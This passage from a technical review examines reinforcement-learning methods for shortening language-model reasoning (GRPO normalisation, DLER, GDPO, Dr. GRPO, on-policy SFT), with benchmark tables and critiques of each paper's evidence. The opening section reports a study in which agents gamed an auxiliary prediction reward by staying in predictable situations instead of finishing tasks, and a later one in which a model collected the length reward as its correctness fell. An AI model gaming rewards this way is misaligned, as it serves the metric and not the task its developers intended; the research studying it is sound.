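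Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how harmful magnification can be, although the study rewarded prediction rather than length. Wang trained Qwen3 agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent predicted its next observation, and it earned a small extra reward when its predictions improved. Early in training, often every attempt in a task's group failed. The prediction reward then supplied most of the variation within the group, and its coefficient cancelled just as $\alpha$ does above.

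Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached ±7 to ±9 at all three settings, compared with about ±0.1 without the division. They can be this large because the software normalised up to 200 steps together. All three runs collapsed to a success rate of 0% or 1%, as the agents stayed in familiar situations that they could predict perfectly instead of finishing tasks.

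Removing only the division raised success to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% from ordinary training without the prediction reward. Keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. The prediction reward itself added nothing, since an agent trained with neither the division nor the reward reached 52.6%.

The lesson applies only partly to length rewards. In efficient reasoning, the closest match is a group in which every rollout succeeds and only length varies. If the model then shortens its answers so much that one fails, the one-point gap between right and wrong answers dominates the standard deviation again, and the update pushes the model towards correctness. Wang's agents had no such correction because their groups contained no successes to compare with.

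The form of the length reward also matters. A reward that depends on every token nearly always leaves some variation to magnify, but truncation and LASER leave none once all the correct responses are within the limit.

### Sums that hide which reward the model earned

Many trainers score correctness and length separately, add the two scores and normalise the total. With GRPO, this can reinforce a short wrong answer as strongly as a short correct one. For example, two groups might each have two rollouts, with rewards written as (correct, short). In the first group the rewards are (0,1) and (0,0), so both answers are wrong and one is short. In the second they are (1,1) and (0,0), so one answer is correct and short and the other is neither. The totals are 1 and 0 in the first group and 2 and 0 in the second, but GRPO gives both groups advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, using the sample standard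 deviation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the same NVIDIA group as DLER, propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds up the results, and then rescales the totals over the whole training batch:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

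With both weights at 1, the group of wrong answers has advantages of ±0.71 before the batch step, and the other group has ±1.41. The weights also multiply the rewards after the division, so they can't cancel within a group as $\alpha$ does.

GDPO doesn't separate every case. Suppose each rollout in a group is either correct or short, but not both. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO. GDPO then can't favour a long correct answer over a short wrong one, which is the choice a designer cares about most. Liu, Dong and colleagues present a group with two long correct answers and a short wrong one as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but by their formula it does so only if the weights differ.

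For mathematics, they trained models for 500 steps, giving one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The figures in brackets are the percentages of responses that exceeded the limit.

| AIME 2024 accuracy, % (over limit, %) | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
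| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO was more accurate on AIME in all three cases and exceeded the length limit less often. Its lead was smaller on the other mathematics benchmarks, where GRPO sometimes scored slightly higher with the 7B and 4B models. The GRPO runs also had no batch normalisation, so the comparison changes two things at once. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed batch normalisation from GDPO, training sometimes failed.

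Their next experiment changed the reward. They paid the length point only for correct answers, which also settles the case that GDPO leaves at zero. On the 7B model, this gives a small experiment in which both the objective and the reward vary:

| AIME 2024 accuracy, % (over limit, %) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length point for any short answer | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Length point for short correct answers only | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |

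Changing the objective added 2.9 or 4.4 points, depending on the reward, and changing the reward added 3.1 or 4.6, depending on the objective. Neither change clearly matters more here, though the new reward also produced many more over-long responses. Lowering the weight of the original length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect under either objective. Liu, Dong and colleagues think training mainly increases whichever reward is easier to obtain, almost regardless of the weights.

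*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that answers questions with a search engine. Wang tried a similar design, which normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution. It prevented the complete collapse, but two runs finished at 27.9% and 32.1%, while all three baseline runs scored above 40%. Separate normalisation still magnifies a small spread within each reward.

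The two studies also had different results when they left out the standard deviation. Doing so rescued Wang's agents. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on a task where a 1.5B model had to call software tools in a set format, and the model never learned the format. Its outputs were valid 0% of the time, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for GDPO, averaged over five runs.

The scale of the rewards may explain the difference. In the tool task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division, a group of responses that differed only in format produced a comparatively weak update. The division magnifies small differences, which helps when the designer wants the model to learn them, as with format, but does harm when they reflect a minor preference that should give way to correctness.

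### The division by response length

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, $n_i$. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalised by 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.0001 per token if it has 10,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias towards long wrong answers in March 2025. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

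Dividing by response length also weakens length rewards. In the earlier truncation example, the 1,500-token correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the 6,000-token correct answer has −0.58. The first is three times the size of the second, but its push per token is twelve times as large. The further a response runs past the limit, the weaker the penalty on each of its tokens.

Dr. GRPO replaces $n_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length, because the gradient of the expected reward is a sum over tokens, with no division by the length of the individual response. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found division by response length in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not include it.

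They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Under both methods, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On the test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. They concluded that the loss function caused some of the growth in length that others had attributed to emerging reasoning ability. However, Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

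Later studies mostly confirm the direction of the bias but differ on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to GSM8K questions from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212. This change is small and was measured on only 100 questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected loss and found the same performance trends.

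*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO may be modest because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance within a single step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. By the same reasoning, a model that is usually right drifts towards shorter answers, while one that is usually wrong drifts towards longer ones. When efficiency training starts from a capable model, the bias may even help on easy questions.

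The main alternative, which DAPO uses, averages over all the tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that this creates a different imbalance. If two correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones have 3,000 each, the wrong answers supply three quarters of the tokens and carry three times the weight of the correct ones. This suppresses long failures, which helps efficiency, but it can destabilise training. Huang and colleagues average tokens separately for responses with positive advantages and those with negative ones, then weight the two averages by the number of responses in each set.

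They compared the three methods on two models and two training sets, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks, was as follows:

| Model and training set | Average per response (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
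| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's original averaging did better than DAPO's in three of the four cases, so DAPO's popular correction isn't reliably an improvement. Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over all tokens suits models whose responses vary widely in length, while averaging per response suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their correct ones. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO as fixed settings of a single function that weights responses by length, and adjusts the setting during training.

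The starting model affects how much dividing by response length matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found GRPO unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation of response lengths for a single question averaged 1.10 times their mean. DRPO was also unstable on that model, because its score divides by response length too. On the 1.5B DeepSeek model, the ratio was 0.45 and both methods trained stably.

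## Does a better optimisation recipe make the choice of length penalty unimportant?

If the training update can make a sensible length reward fail, a better update might make a crude one work. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with DLER (Doing Length Penalty Right). Earlier work had found that truncation reduced accuracy and had turned to more elaborate rewards. They kept truncation and changed the optimisation instead. They concluded that, with good optimisation, the choice of penalty only determines how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for shorter responses.

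Their diagnosis used the 7B DeepSeek model and DeepScaleR-Preview, a set of 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. Each training step used 512 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the truncation limit was 4,000 tokens.

### Noisy advantages

Before training, the team measured the variance of the model's advantages under four truncation limits. It rose from 0.29 at 16,000 tokens to 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. They concluded that truncation makes the rewards noisier, and that the noise biases GRPO's advantages.

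The figures are hard to interpret. They can't be the variance of the raw rewards, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. After GRPO's normalisation, the variance is about 1 in a group with mixed rewards and 0 in a group whose rewards are all the same. An average of 0.40 may therefore mean that about 40% of the questions had mixed rewards, which would fit the team's finding that nearly half had no rewarded response. If so, the tighter limit produced more groups to learn from, but not necessarily more noise.

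The appendix proof that a larger variance means a larger bias is wrong in its last step. That step assumes the expected value of $1/D$ grows with the noise, where $D$ is the group's standard deviation, but noisier rewards make $D$ larger and $1/D$ smaller. The case for the repair therefore depends on the training runs.

The repair is batch normalisation of advantages. The trainer still subtracts the mean reward of each question's group, but divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch:

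$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

The full formula also subtracts the batch mean, which is already zero when averaged over responses. The idea of normalising over the batch comes from *REINFORCE++* (2025), which argues that dividing by batch statistics adds almost no bias because they are nearly constant in a large batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists Mistral's Magistral among the systems that normalise in two steps.

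Suppose one question has a single rewarded response out of 16 and another has eight. Under GRPO, the lone success has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the eight has +1. If those two questions made up the batch, batch normalisation would change these to +2.39 and +1.27. Truncation probably creates many lone successes, because the model only occasionally finishes some questions in time, and GRPO gives those few responses by far the largest weight. This weighting may explain the benefit better than the variance argument does.

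During training, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses became shorter. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and reached about three points above GRPO's at a similar length, but was still below the original model's.

### Clipped words and falling entropy

The remaining loss coincided with entropy collapse. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the tokens clipping removed from the update made up only about 1% of all tokens, but many were words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new step or change direction. The model had given these tokens low probabilities at points where its predictions for the next token were uncertain.

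Clipping restricts rare tokens most because it limits the ratio of new to old probability. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a 50% probability can rise to 60% before it stops contributing to the gradient, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DLER keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one to 1.28, a technique from DAPO called Clip-Higher. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes Clip-Higher as a way to make unlikely, exploratory tokens more probable. With this change, entropy in the DLER runs rose after an initial drop instead of vanishing. DLER gives no separate accuracy figure for the change.

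The higher clipping limit lets training reinforce words like "wait" where they help, even though they make responses longer. Truncation limits how many of these words a rewarded response can contain. After training, the 7B model averaged 51 of them per AIME response, down from 207.

Clipping matters here because DLER makes eight updates from each batch of rollouts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* avoids the problem by making only one. In its preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, length and accuracy both fell with 16 updates per batch, while training was stable with one update per smaller batch. Making one update per batch may therefore prevent some of this damage without changing the clipping limits.

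### Questions with nothing to compare

At the start of DLER's training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because every response ran past 4,000 tokens. Later, all 16 earned a reward on nearly 40% of the questions. In both cases, every rollout in the group has an advantage of zero. *TRiMS* (2026), which also trains with truncation, found that early in training every rollout earned zero on more than half of its questions.

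DLER also takes dynamic sampling from DAPO. The trainer discards groups of responses whose rewards are all the same and samples new questions until the batch is full. Without dynamic sampling, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. When it was added, responses shortened quickly and then grew again, closer to the limit.

The effect probably comes from the smaller number of useful questions. If half of a batch has zero advantages, the update depends on the other half and is noisier. Under batch normalisation, the zeros also reduce the standard deviation, which makes the remaining advantages about 40% larger. The team's explanation is that easy questions come to dominate the batch and the model overfits to short answers, but a group with zero advantages can't push the model towards anything.

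Filling the batch takes extra sampling. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that dynamic sampling removed 60.7% of the groups in one run. At that rate, a trainer needs about 1,300 questions to fill a batch of 512. To avoid the delays this causes, *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) predicts from earlier steps how many questions to sample. Two runs with the same number of steps may therefore have used very different numbers of rollouts.

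The team reports a separate accuracy gain only for batch normalisation. Adding higher clipping and dynamic sampling together recovered the rest of the lost accuracy while using fewer tokens.

DLER's recipe may also include a loss averaged over all tokens, which the DLER paper doesn't list. The same team's GDPO paper lists this loss, taken from DAPO, as part of DLER's set-up, but the loss given in the DLER paper averages over each response, as in GRPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *QLPO* that the token average is the default in veRL, the training library DLER uses. The DLER paper's GRPO runs probably used the token average too, in which case it can't explain DLER's gains over GRPO.

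### What the full recipe achieved

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the 7B model for 450 steps with the full recipe and also trained the 1.5B model. They sampled 16 responses of up to 32,000 tokens for each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent and includes results for LASER-DE, the most accurate of the earlier methods on most of these tests.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad | Average tokens |
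|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B original | 84.3 | 29.8 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 10,499 |
| 1.5B LASER-DE | 85.3 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 42.7 | 46.2 | 4,882 |
| 1.5B DLER | 87.0 | 34.4 | 70.5 | 43.6 | 48.3 | 2,466 |
| 7B original | 93.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 7,747 |
| 7B LASER-DE | 93.5 | 55.2 | 82.8 | 50.2 | 57.9 | 3,209 |
| 7B DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 2,405 |

DLER cut the average length by 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. Accuracy rose on every benchmark, though by only 0.2 points on AIME for the 7B model. This is strong evidence that truncation need not reduce accuracy below the original model's.

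DLER's results don't show that shortening responses leaves accuracy unharmed, because reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to improve these models anyway. When Chen and colleagues trained the same 7B model with plain GRPO and no length penalty, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 58.5% on OlympiadBench and from 88.0% to 92.1% on MATH500. A better comparison for DLER would be a model trained the same way but without a length limit, which the table doesn't include.

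Much of DLER's advantage over LASER-DE comes from shorter wrong answers. On AIME, the two 7B models used similar numbers of reasoning steps in correct answers, 108 for DLER and 122 for LASER-DE. In wrong answers, DLER used 131 steps and LASER-DE used 240. LASER-DE's reward is designed to encourage longer attempts when the model hasn't found the answer, so this gap reflects the choice of reward as well as DLER's better optimisation recipe.

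Shorter responses also let a user sample more of them in the same time. On one GPU, the original 7B model took 221 seconds to produce 16 responses to an AIME question, with a Pass@16 of 83.3%. DLER produced 256 responses in 85 seconds and reached the same score. With only 16 responses, however, DLER scored 75.2%, eight points below the original model, although the two were level on single responses.

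That loss is hard to reconcile with the team's view that the recipe preserves exploration. They found that DLER's responses had slightly more high-entropy tokens than the original model's, while LASER-DE's had fewer. Evidently, variety in individual tokens doesn't guarantee variety in solutions. A high Pass@N also helps in practice only if something can pick out the correct response, so the time saved is most useful where answers are easy to check.

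### Swapping the penalty

The most direct way to test the claim is to change the reward while keeping the recipe fixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues used the DLER recipe to train the 7B model with each of four length penalties: truncation, LASER, L1-Max and a cosine penalty, which varies smoothly with the distance from the target length. They plotted accuracy against response length on MATH, AIME 2024 and Olympiad.

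On all three benchmarks, DLER-trained models made up the whole accuracy–length frontier. Changing the penalty moved the result along this frontier, since penalties that gave shorter answers also gave lower accuracy. LASER with a 4,000-token target, trained with DLER, was more accurate than the published LASER-D and LASER-DE models while using fewer tokens or about as many. Truncation was competitive with the other penalties and required less compute for training, because rollouts stop at the limit, whereas LASER and L1-Max need complete responses.

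A test that separates the recipe from the reward would train models with at least two penalties, using both the old and new recipes for each. The team did this for truncation, but trained LASER only with the new recipe, DLER. For the old recipe, they used the LASER team's released models, which were trained with LASER-D and LASER-DE. These variants adjust the target for difficulty, so the LASER comparison changes both the reward and the recipe.

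The main results also use released models for all the earlier methods. LASER-DE and AdaptThink used the same training questions as DLER, while LC-R1 used different ones and VeriThinker used supervised training. By contrast, *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) retrained all its baselines on the DeepScaleR questions.

The comparison can also depend on which released model is tested. In the DLER team's tests, the 1.5B LASER-DE model gained only 0.8 points on AIME. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that LASER-D gained 5.3 points with 64% fewer tokens, a gain similar to DLER's 4.6. DLER's responses were still much shorter, with a 79% cut in length on AIME.

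A frontier also forms whenever no result beats another on both accuracy and length. Suppose one penalty reaches 55% with 3,000 tokens and another reaches 56% with 4,000. The second might still be the worse design if the first would reach 57% with a looser limit. Showing that two penalties have the same trade-off requires varying the strength of each and comparing them at equal lengths. The swap has too few settings per penalty to show this.

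The DLER team doesn't report repeated runs, and batch normalisation's three-point gain is about one AIME question. Testing every ten steps shows the gap persisted during that run, but another run could have turned out differently. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, one training run with a length penalty failed, and a second with identical settings succeeded.

The swap also doesn't establish whether the objective caused the improvement, because dynamic sampling changes the training data. Chen and colleagues classify dynamic sampling as sample selection, which can shorten responses even when the reward is unchanged. Their own method, QLPO, generates 16 rollouts and trains on eight, favouring short correct answers and long wrong ones. On AIME, it cut the 7B model's responses to 9,223 tokens, compared with 12,237 for plain GRPO, with slightly higher accuracy.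 In DLER, the only measured gain from the objective alone is the three points from batch normalisation.

The penalties in the swap were all reasonable, but a worse one can still reduce accuracy. The same team's GDPO experiments reused most of the DLER recipe, including the training questions, group size, batch size and 4,000-token target, but their main reward also gave credit for short wrong answers. Within about 100 steps, the 1.5B model was earning nearly the full length reward while its correctness fell. Even with GDPO, it finished five points below DLER on AIME. The runs also differed in normalisation and maximum response length, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

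On AIME, limiting the length point to correct answers traded brevity for accuracy, much like a move along the frontier. But when GRPO was used with both rewards on the 7B model, the new reward gave lower accuracy on MATH, AMC and Olympiad and also a larger share of over-long responses.

### Adjusting the limit and training a stronger model

Difficulty-aware DLER changes the reward after the main recipe by training the finished DLER models for another 150 steps with two truncation limits. The limit drops to 2,000 tokens for questions the model solves in at least half of its rollouts and stays at 4,000 for the rest.

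| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B DLER | 87.0 | 34.4 | 70.5 | 43.6 | 48.3 | 2,466 |
| 1.5B difficulty-aware | 86.7 | 34.4 | 72.4 | 44.9 | 48.7 | 2,106 |
| 7B DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 2,405 |
| 7B difficulty-aware | 94.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 2,167 |

The reported further cuts in response length are 15% for the 1.5B model and 11% for the 7B, although the 7B averages work out to 10%. The 7B model lost 1.7 points on AIME and a little accuracy on average, so its result is another point along the frontier between accuracy and length. The 1.5B model improved on both measures, with shorter responses and a rise in average accuracy from 56.7% to 57.4%.

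The second result conflicts with the claim that changing the penalty no longer advances the frontier, because Liu, Dong and colleagues themselves describe difficulty-aware truncation as advancing it. The extra 150 training steps may explain some of the improvement, and the team reports no model trained for those steps with the limit fixed at 4,000.

The recipe was less successful on a stronger model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. The team set a looser limit of 6,000 tokens and raised the upper clipping limit to 1.36. Average length fell by about 55%, from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. Their text gives the starting length as 6,728, which doesn't match the reported percentage. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 95.4% to 95.0% on MATH, but rose slightly on the other three benchmarks.

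The team blames the training data, since public problems may be too easy for a model this capable. That is plausible, but they had no harder data to test it on. If they are right, the data can limit the result even when both the reward and the optimisation are good.

Merging the two models recovered the lost accuracy. The merge took the largest 25% of weight changes, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens across the benchmarks, 46% fewer than the original. Simple averaging of the two models either recovered little accuracy or made responses much longer again. Merging happens after training and changes neither the reward nor the objective.

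### Evidence from other teams

Liu, Dong and colleagues have released DLER's training code and models, but no other team appears to have published a retraining. Zhao and colleagues cite DLER to support their claim about objectives but do not include it among the ten baselines they compare with their own method.

Retraining would be worthwhile because results in this field don't always carry over to other set-ups. GFPO, a method published in 2025, is meant to shorten responses by training only on the shortest rollouts in each group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that two models gave longer responses when trained with GFPO than without it. Chen and colleagues also found that GFPO made responses longer in their set-up. They suggest that it discards the long wrong answers that the model needs to learn to avoid.

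*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* provides the closest independent check on the penalty swap. It compares Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, and includes a sweep over strengths, which the DLER experiment lacks. The three methods gave similar results, which supports the view that reasonable penalties are largely interchangeable, though the comparison left out truncation, LASER and L1-Max.

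It gives less support to the idea that length penalties are interchangeable because of DLER's optimisation. The set-up used dynamic sampling but kept GRPO's group normalisation, and the clipping limits had no effect because there was only one update per batch. DRPO also changes the objective, yet its results followed much the same pattern as those of the two reward penalties.

The same experiments suggest another reason why DLER's accuracy could rise as its responses shortened. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, so some shortening helped under any of the penalties. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, while training without a penalty gave 19.5% with over 12,000. Models that wrote longer responses gave more scattered answers, but their most common answer across many samples still tended to be correct more often than that of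 models that wrote shorter ones.

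## Is supervised training on a model's own short, correct answers enough?

DLER fixed problems in GRPO but kept the algorithm. Four months later, Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of truncation reward but removed GRPO's KL term, standard deviation and group mean. This reduces the method to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. At every step, the trainer samples new responses from the model and uses those that are correct and short enough as the examples. Responses sampled from the current version of the model are called on-policy data, so the method is called on-policy SFT.

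### From GRPO to a supervised loss

The derivation follows the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues assume one update per batch of rollouts, so the probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. For one question, GRPO's gradient is then

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\left[\hat{A}_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})} - 1\right)\right]\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

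Here $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$ is the probability the current policy gives token $t$ of response $i$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives it. The last factor is the direction that makes the token more probable, and the square bracket sets how far to move in that direction. Most of the derivation is simplifying the bracket.

Dropping the KL term leaves only the advantage. The term became standard in training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a neural network that is reliable only on text like its training data. Zhao and colleagues consider it redundant here because a program can check correctness and length on any text. Dropping it also means the trainer needs no reference model in memory. But the KL term can also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. After Hou and colleagues trained on mathematics with ThinkPrune, their final 1.5B model's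 accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge changed by at most 1.5 points. On-policy SFT has no comparable test outside mathematics, although its low learning rate, $10^{-7}$, probably keeps the model close to its starting point.

Dropping the standard deviation leaves $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$. It is dropped because group normalisation is known to magnify small reward differences and can hide which of several rewards a response earned. Neither flaw matters much under truncation. There is only one reward, so it can't be confused with another. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of a group with mixed rewards lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it favours one question over another by a factor of 1.5 at most. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, also found that normalisation made little difference with a right-or-wrong reward.

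Dropping the group mean is the boldest change, because it removes every negative weight. In the earlier group of four responses, the weights change as follows:

| Weight on each response | 1,500 tokens, correct | 6,000 tokens, correct | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Without the standard deviation | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Without the mean as well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

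The weight is now just the truncation reward, so training either uses a response or ignores it. Zhao and colleagues argue that subtracting the mean reduces noise, which helps when a weak model has to discover how to reason. A model that already reasons well only has to favour the shorter of the solutions it can produce.

Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the direction of the update averaged over many samples, because making some responses more probable makes the others less probable. Without the subtraction, though, the update from any one sample can be considerably noisier. If all eight rollouts for a question pass the filter, GRPO gives them zero advantage, but on-policy SFT reinforces all eight, and the resulting updates cancel only on average. In DLER's training, nearly 40% of questions eventually reached this state. The SFT loss also gives more weight to easy questions, because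 a question with eight passing responses supplies eight times as many examples as a question with one.

The final change replaces the division by each response's own length with a division by $M$, the length of the longest response kept in the batch. Otherwise, short and possibly noisy responses would have disproportionately large gradients. The objective is now

$$J = \frac{1}{G\,M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

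Apart from the scaling factor, this is the standard supervised loss. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also has the same gradient as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992.

### Accuracy, length and training cost

Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek models for one pass through the DeepScaleR questions, with eight rollouts per question and a limit of 3,500 tokens. For testing, they raised the limit to 32,768 tokens. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The baseline with the most similar loss, Concise Reasoning Self-Training (CRST), fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of its own concise solutions.

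| Method | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| L1-Max | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |
| LASER | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| Arora and Zanette | 58.3 | 5,811 | 71.7 | 5,472 |
| O1-Pruner | 57.2 | 4,787 | 72.8 | 7,162 |
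| CRST | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |

On-policy SFT shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 79% and the 7B model's by 70%. On the smaller model, it was the most accurate method and produced the shortest responses. On the larger model, LASER matched its accuracy but used about 50% more tokens, while L1-Max produced slightly shorter responses but was 5.5 points less accurate.

Accuracy fell on some benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The 7B model lost 1.0 to 1.6 points on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, and gained 1.4 on AIME 2025. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.7 on AIME 2025.

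Many of these differences could be sampling error. Zhao and colleagues report sampling 64 responses for each AIME and AMC question, but nearly all their AIME scores are multiples of 1/150 and nearly all their AMC scores are multiples of 1/200. This is the pattern we would expect if they sampled five responses for each of 30 AIME and 40 AMC questions. In that case, each AIME score has a sampling error of perhaps two or three points. That would also help explain why their AIME 2024 score for the original 1.5B model is more than four points below other teams' scores.

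Pass@N also held up, going from the original model's 73.5% to 73.6% for the 1.5B model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the 7B. This is a little surprising, since other researchers have found that learning from wrong answers helps keep a model's solutions varied. But Pass@N would be a weak test of variety with only five samples.

The 7B model averaged 4,039 tokens on AIME 2025, more than any response it was trained on, so the trained models did not simply stop at the limit. To find what had changed, Zhao and colleagues fed the original model's chains of thought to the trained model and measured where the two models' next-token predictions differed most. The largest differences were at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". The trained model also more often started a new paragraph where the original continued the same line of thought, and it was more likely to write "we" than "I".

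On one H100 GPU, each training step used about half the memory and half the time of a ThinkPrune step. Response length settled after about 300 steps, compared with 500 for ThinkPrune, so training took about 30% of the time overall. Some of the saving comes from not using a reference model, and the rest comes from updating only on responses that pass the filter. GRPO can also omit the reference model by dropping the KL term, as JustRL does. One pass through 40,000 questions with eight rollouts each produces 320,000 rollouts, whereas DLER's 450 steps used about 3.7 million.

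### The comparison with ThinkPrune

ThinkPrune is the most informative baseline because it uses the same kind of reward as on-policy SFT but trains with GRPO. On-policy SFT was 3.1 points more accurate than ThinkPrune at both model sizes, and it used 22% fewer tokens on the 1.5B model and 41% fewer on the 7B. If everything else matched, the training objective would account for the difference.

It isn't clear that everything else matched. Zhao and colleagues say they trained all models on DeepScaleR, and for the convergence test they gave both methods eight rollouts per question and a batch size of 64. For the benchmark scores, they don't report ThinkPrune's token limit, whether they lowered it in rounds, or how many steps it ran. Since ThinkPrune converges more slowly, stopping both methods at the same early step would favour on-policy SFT. Hou and colleagues also told the model its token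 limit during training in the original ThinkPrune design, while the common prompt in the later comparison doesn't include one.

These results can be checked against Hou and colleagues' own, which come from training the same two models on just 2,470 old competition problems, with 16 rollouts per question and a token limit lowered from 4,000 to 2,000. The table averages over the three benchmarks the two papers share (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023). It measures each change in accuracy from the same team's score for the original model, which partly corrects for differences between the teams' graders.

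| Method | 1.5B accuracy change (points) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy change (points) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy SFT | +1.9 | 2,380 | −1.3 | 2,578 |
| ThinkPrune, run by Zhao and colleagues | −0.9 | 3,035 | −3.4 | 4,187 |
| ThinkPrune, run by Hou and colleagues | +0.3 | 3,536 | −1.3 | 4,735 |

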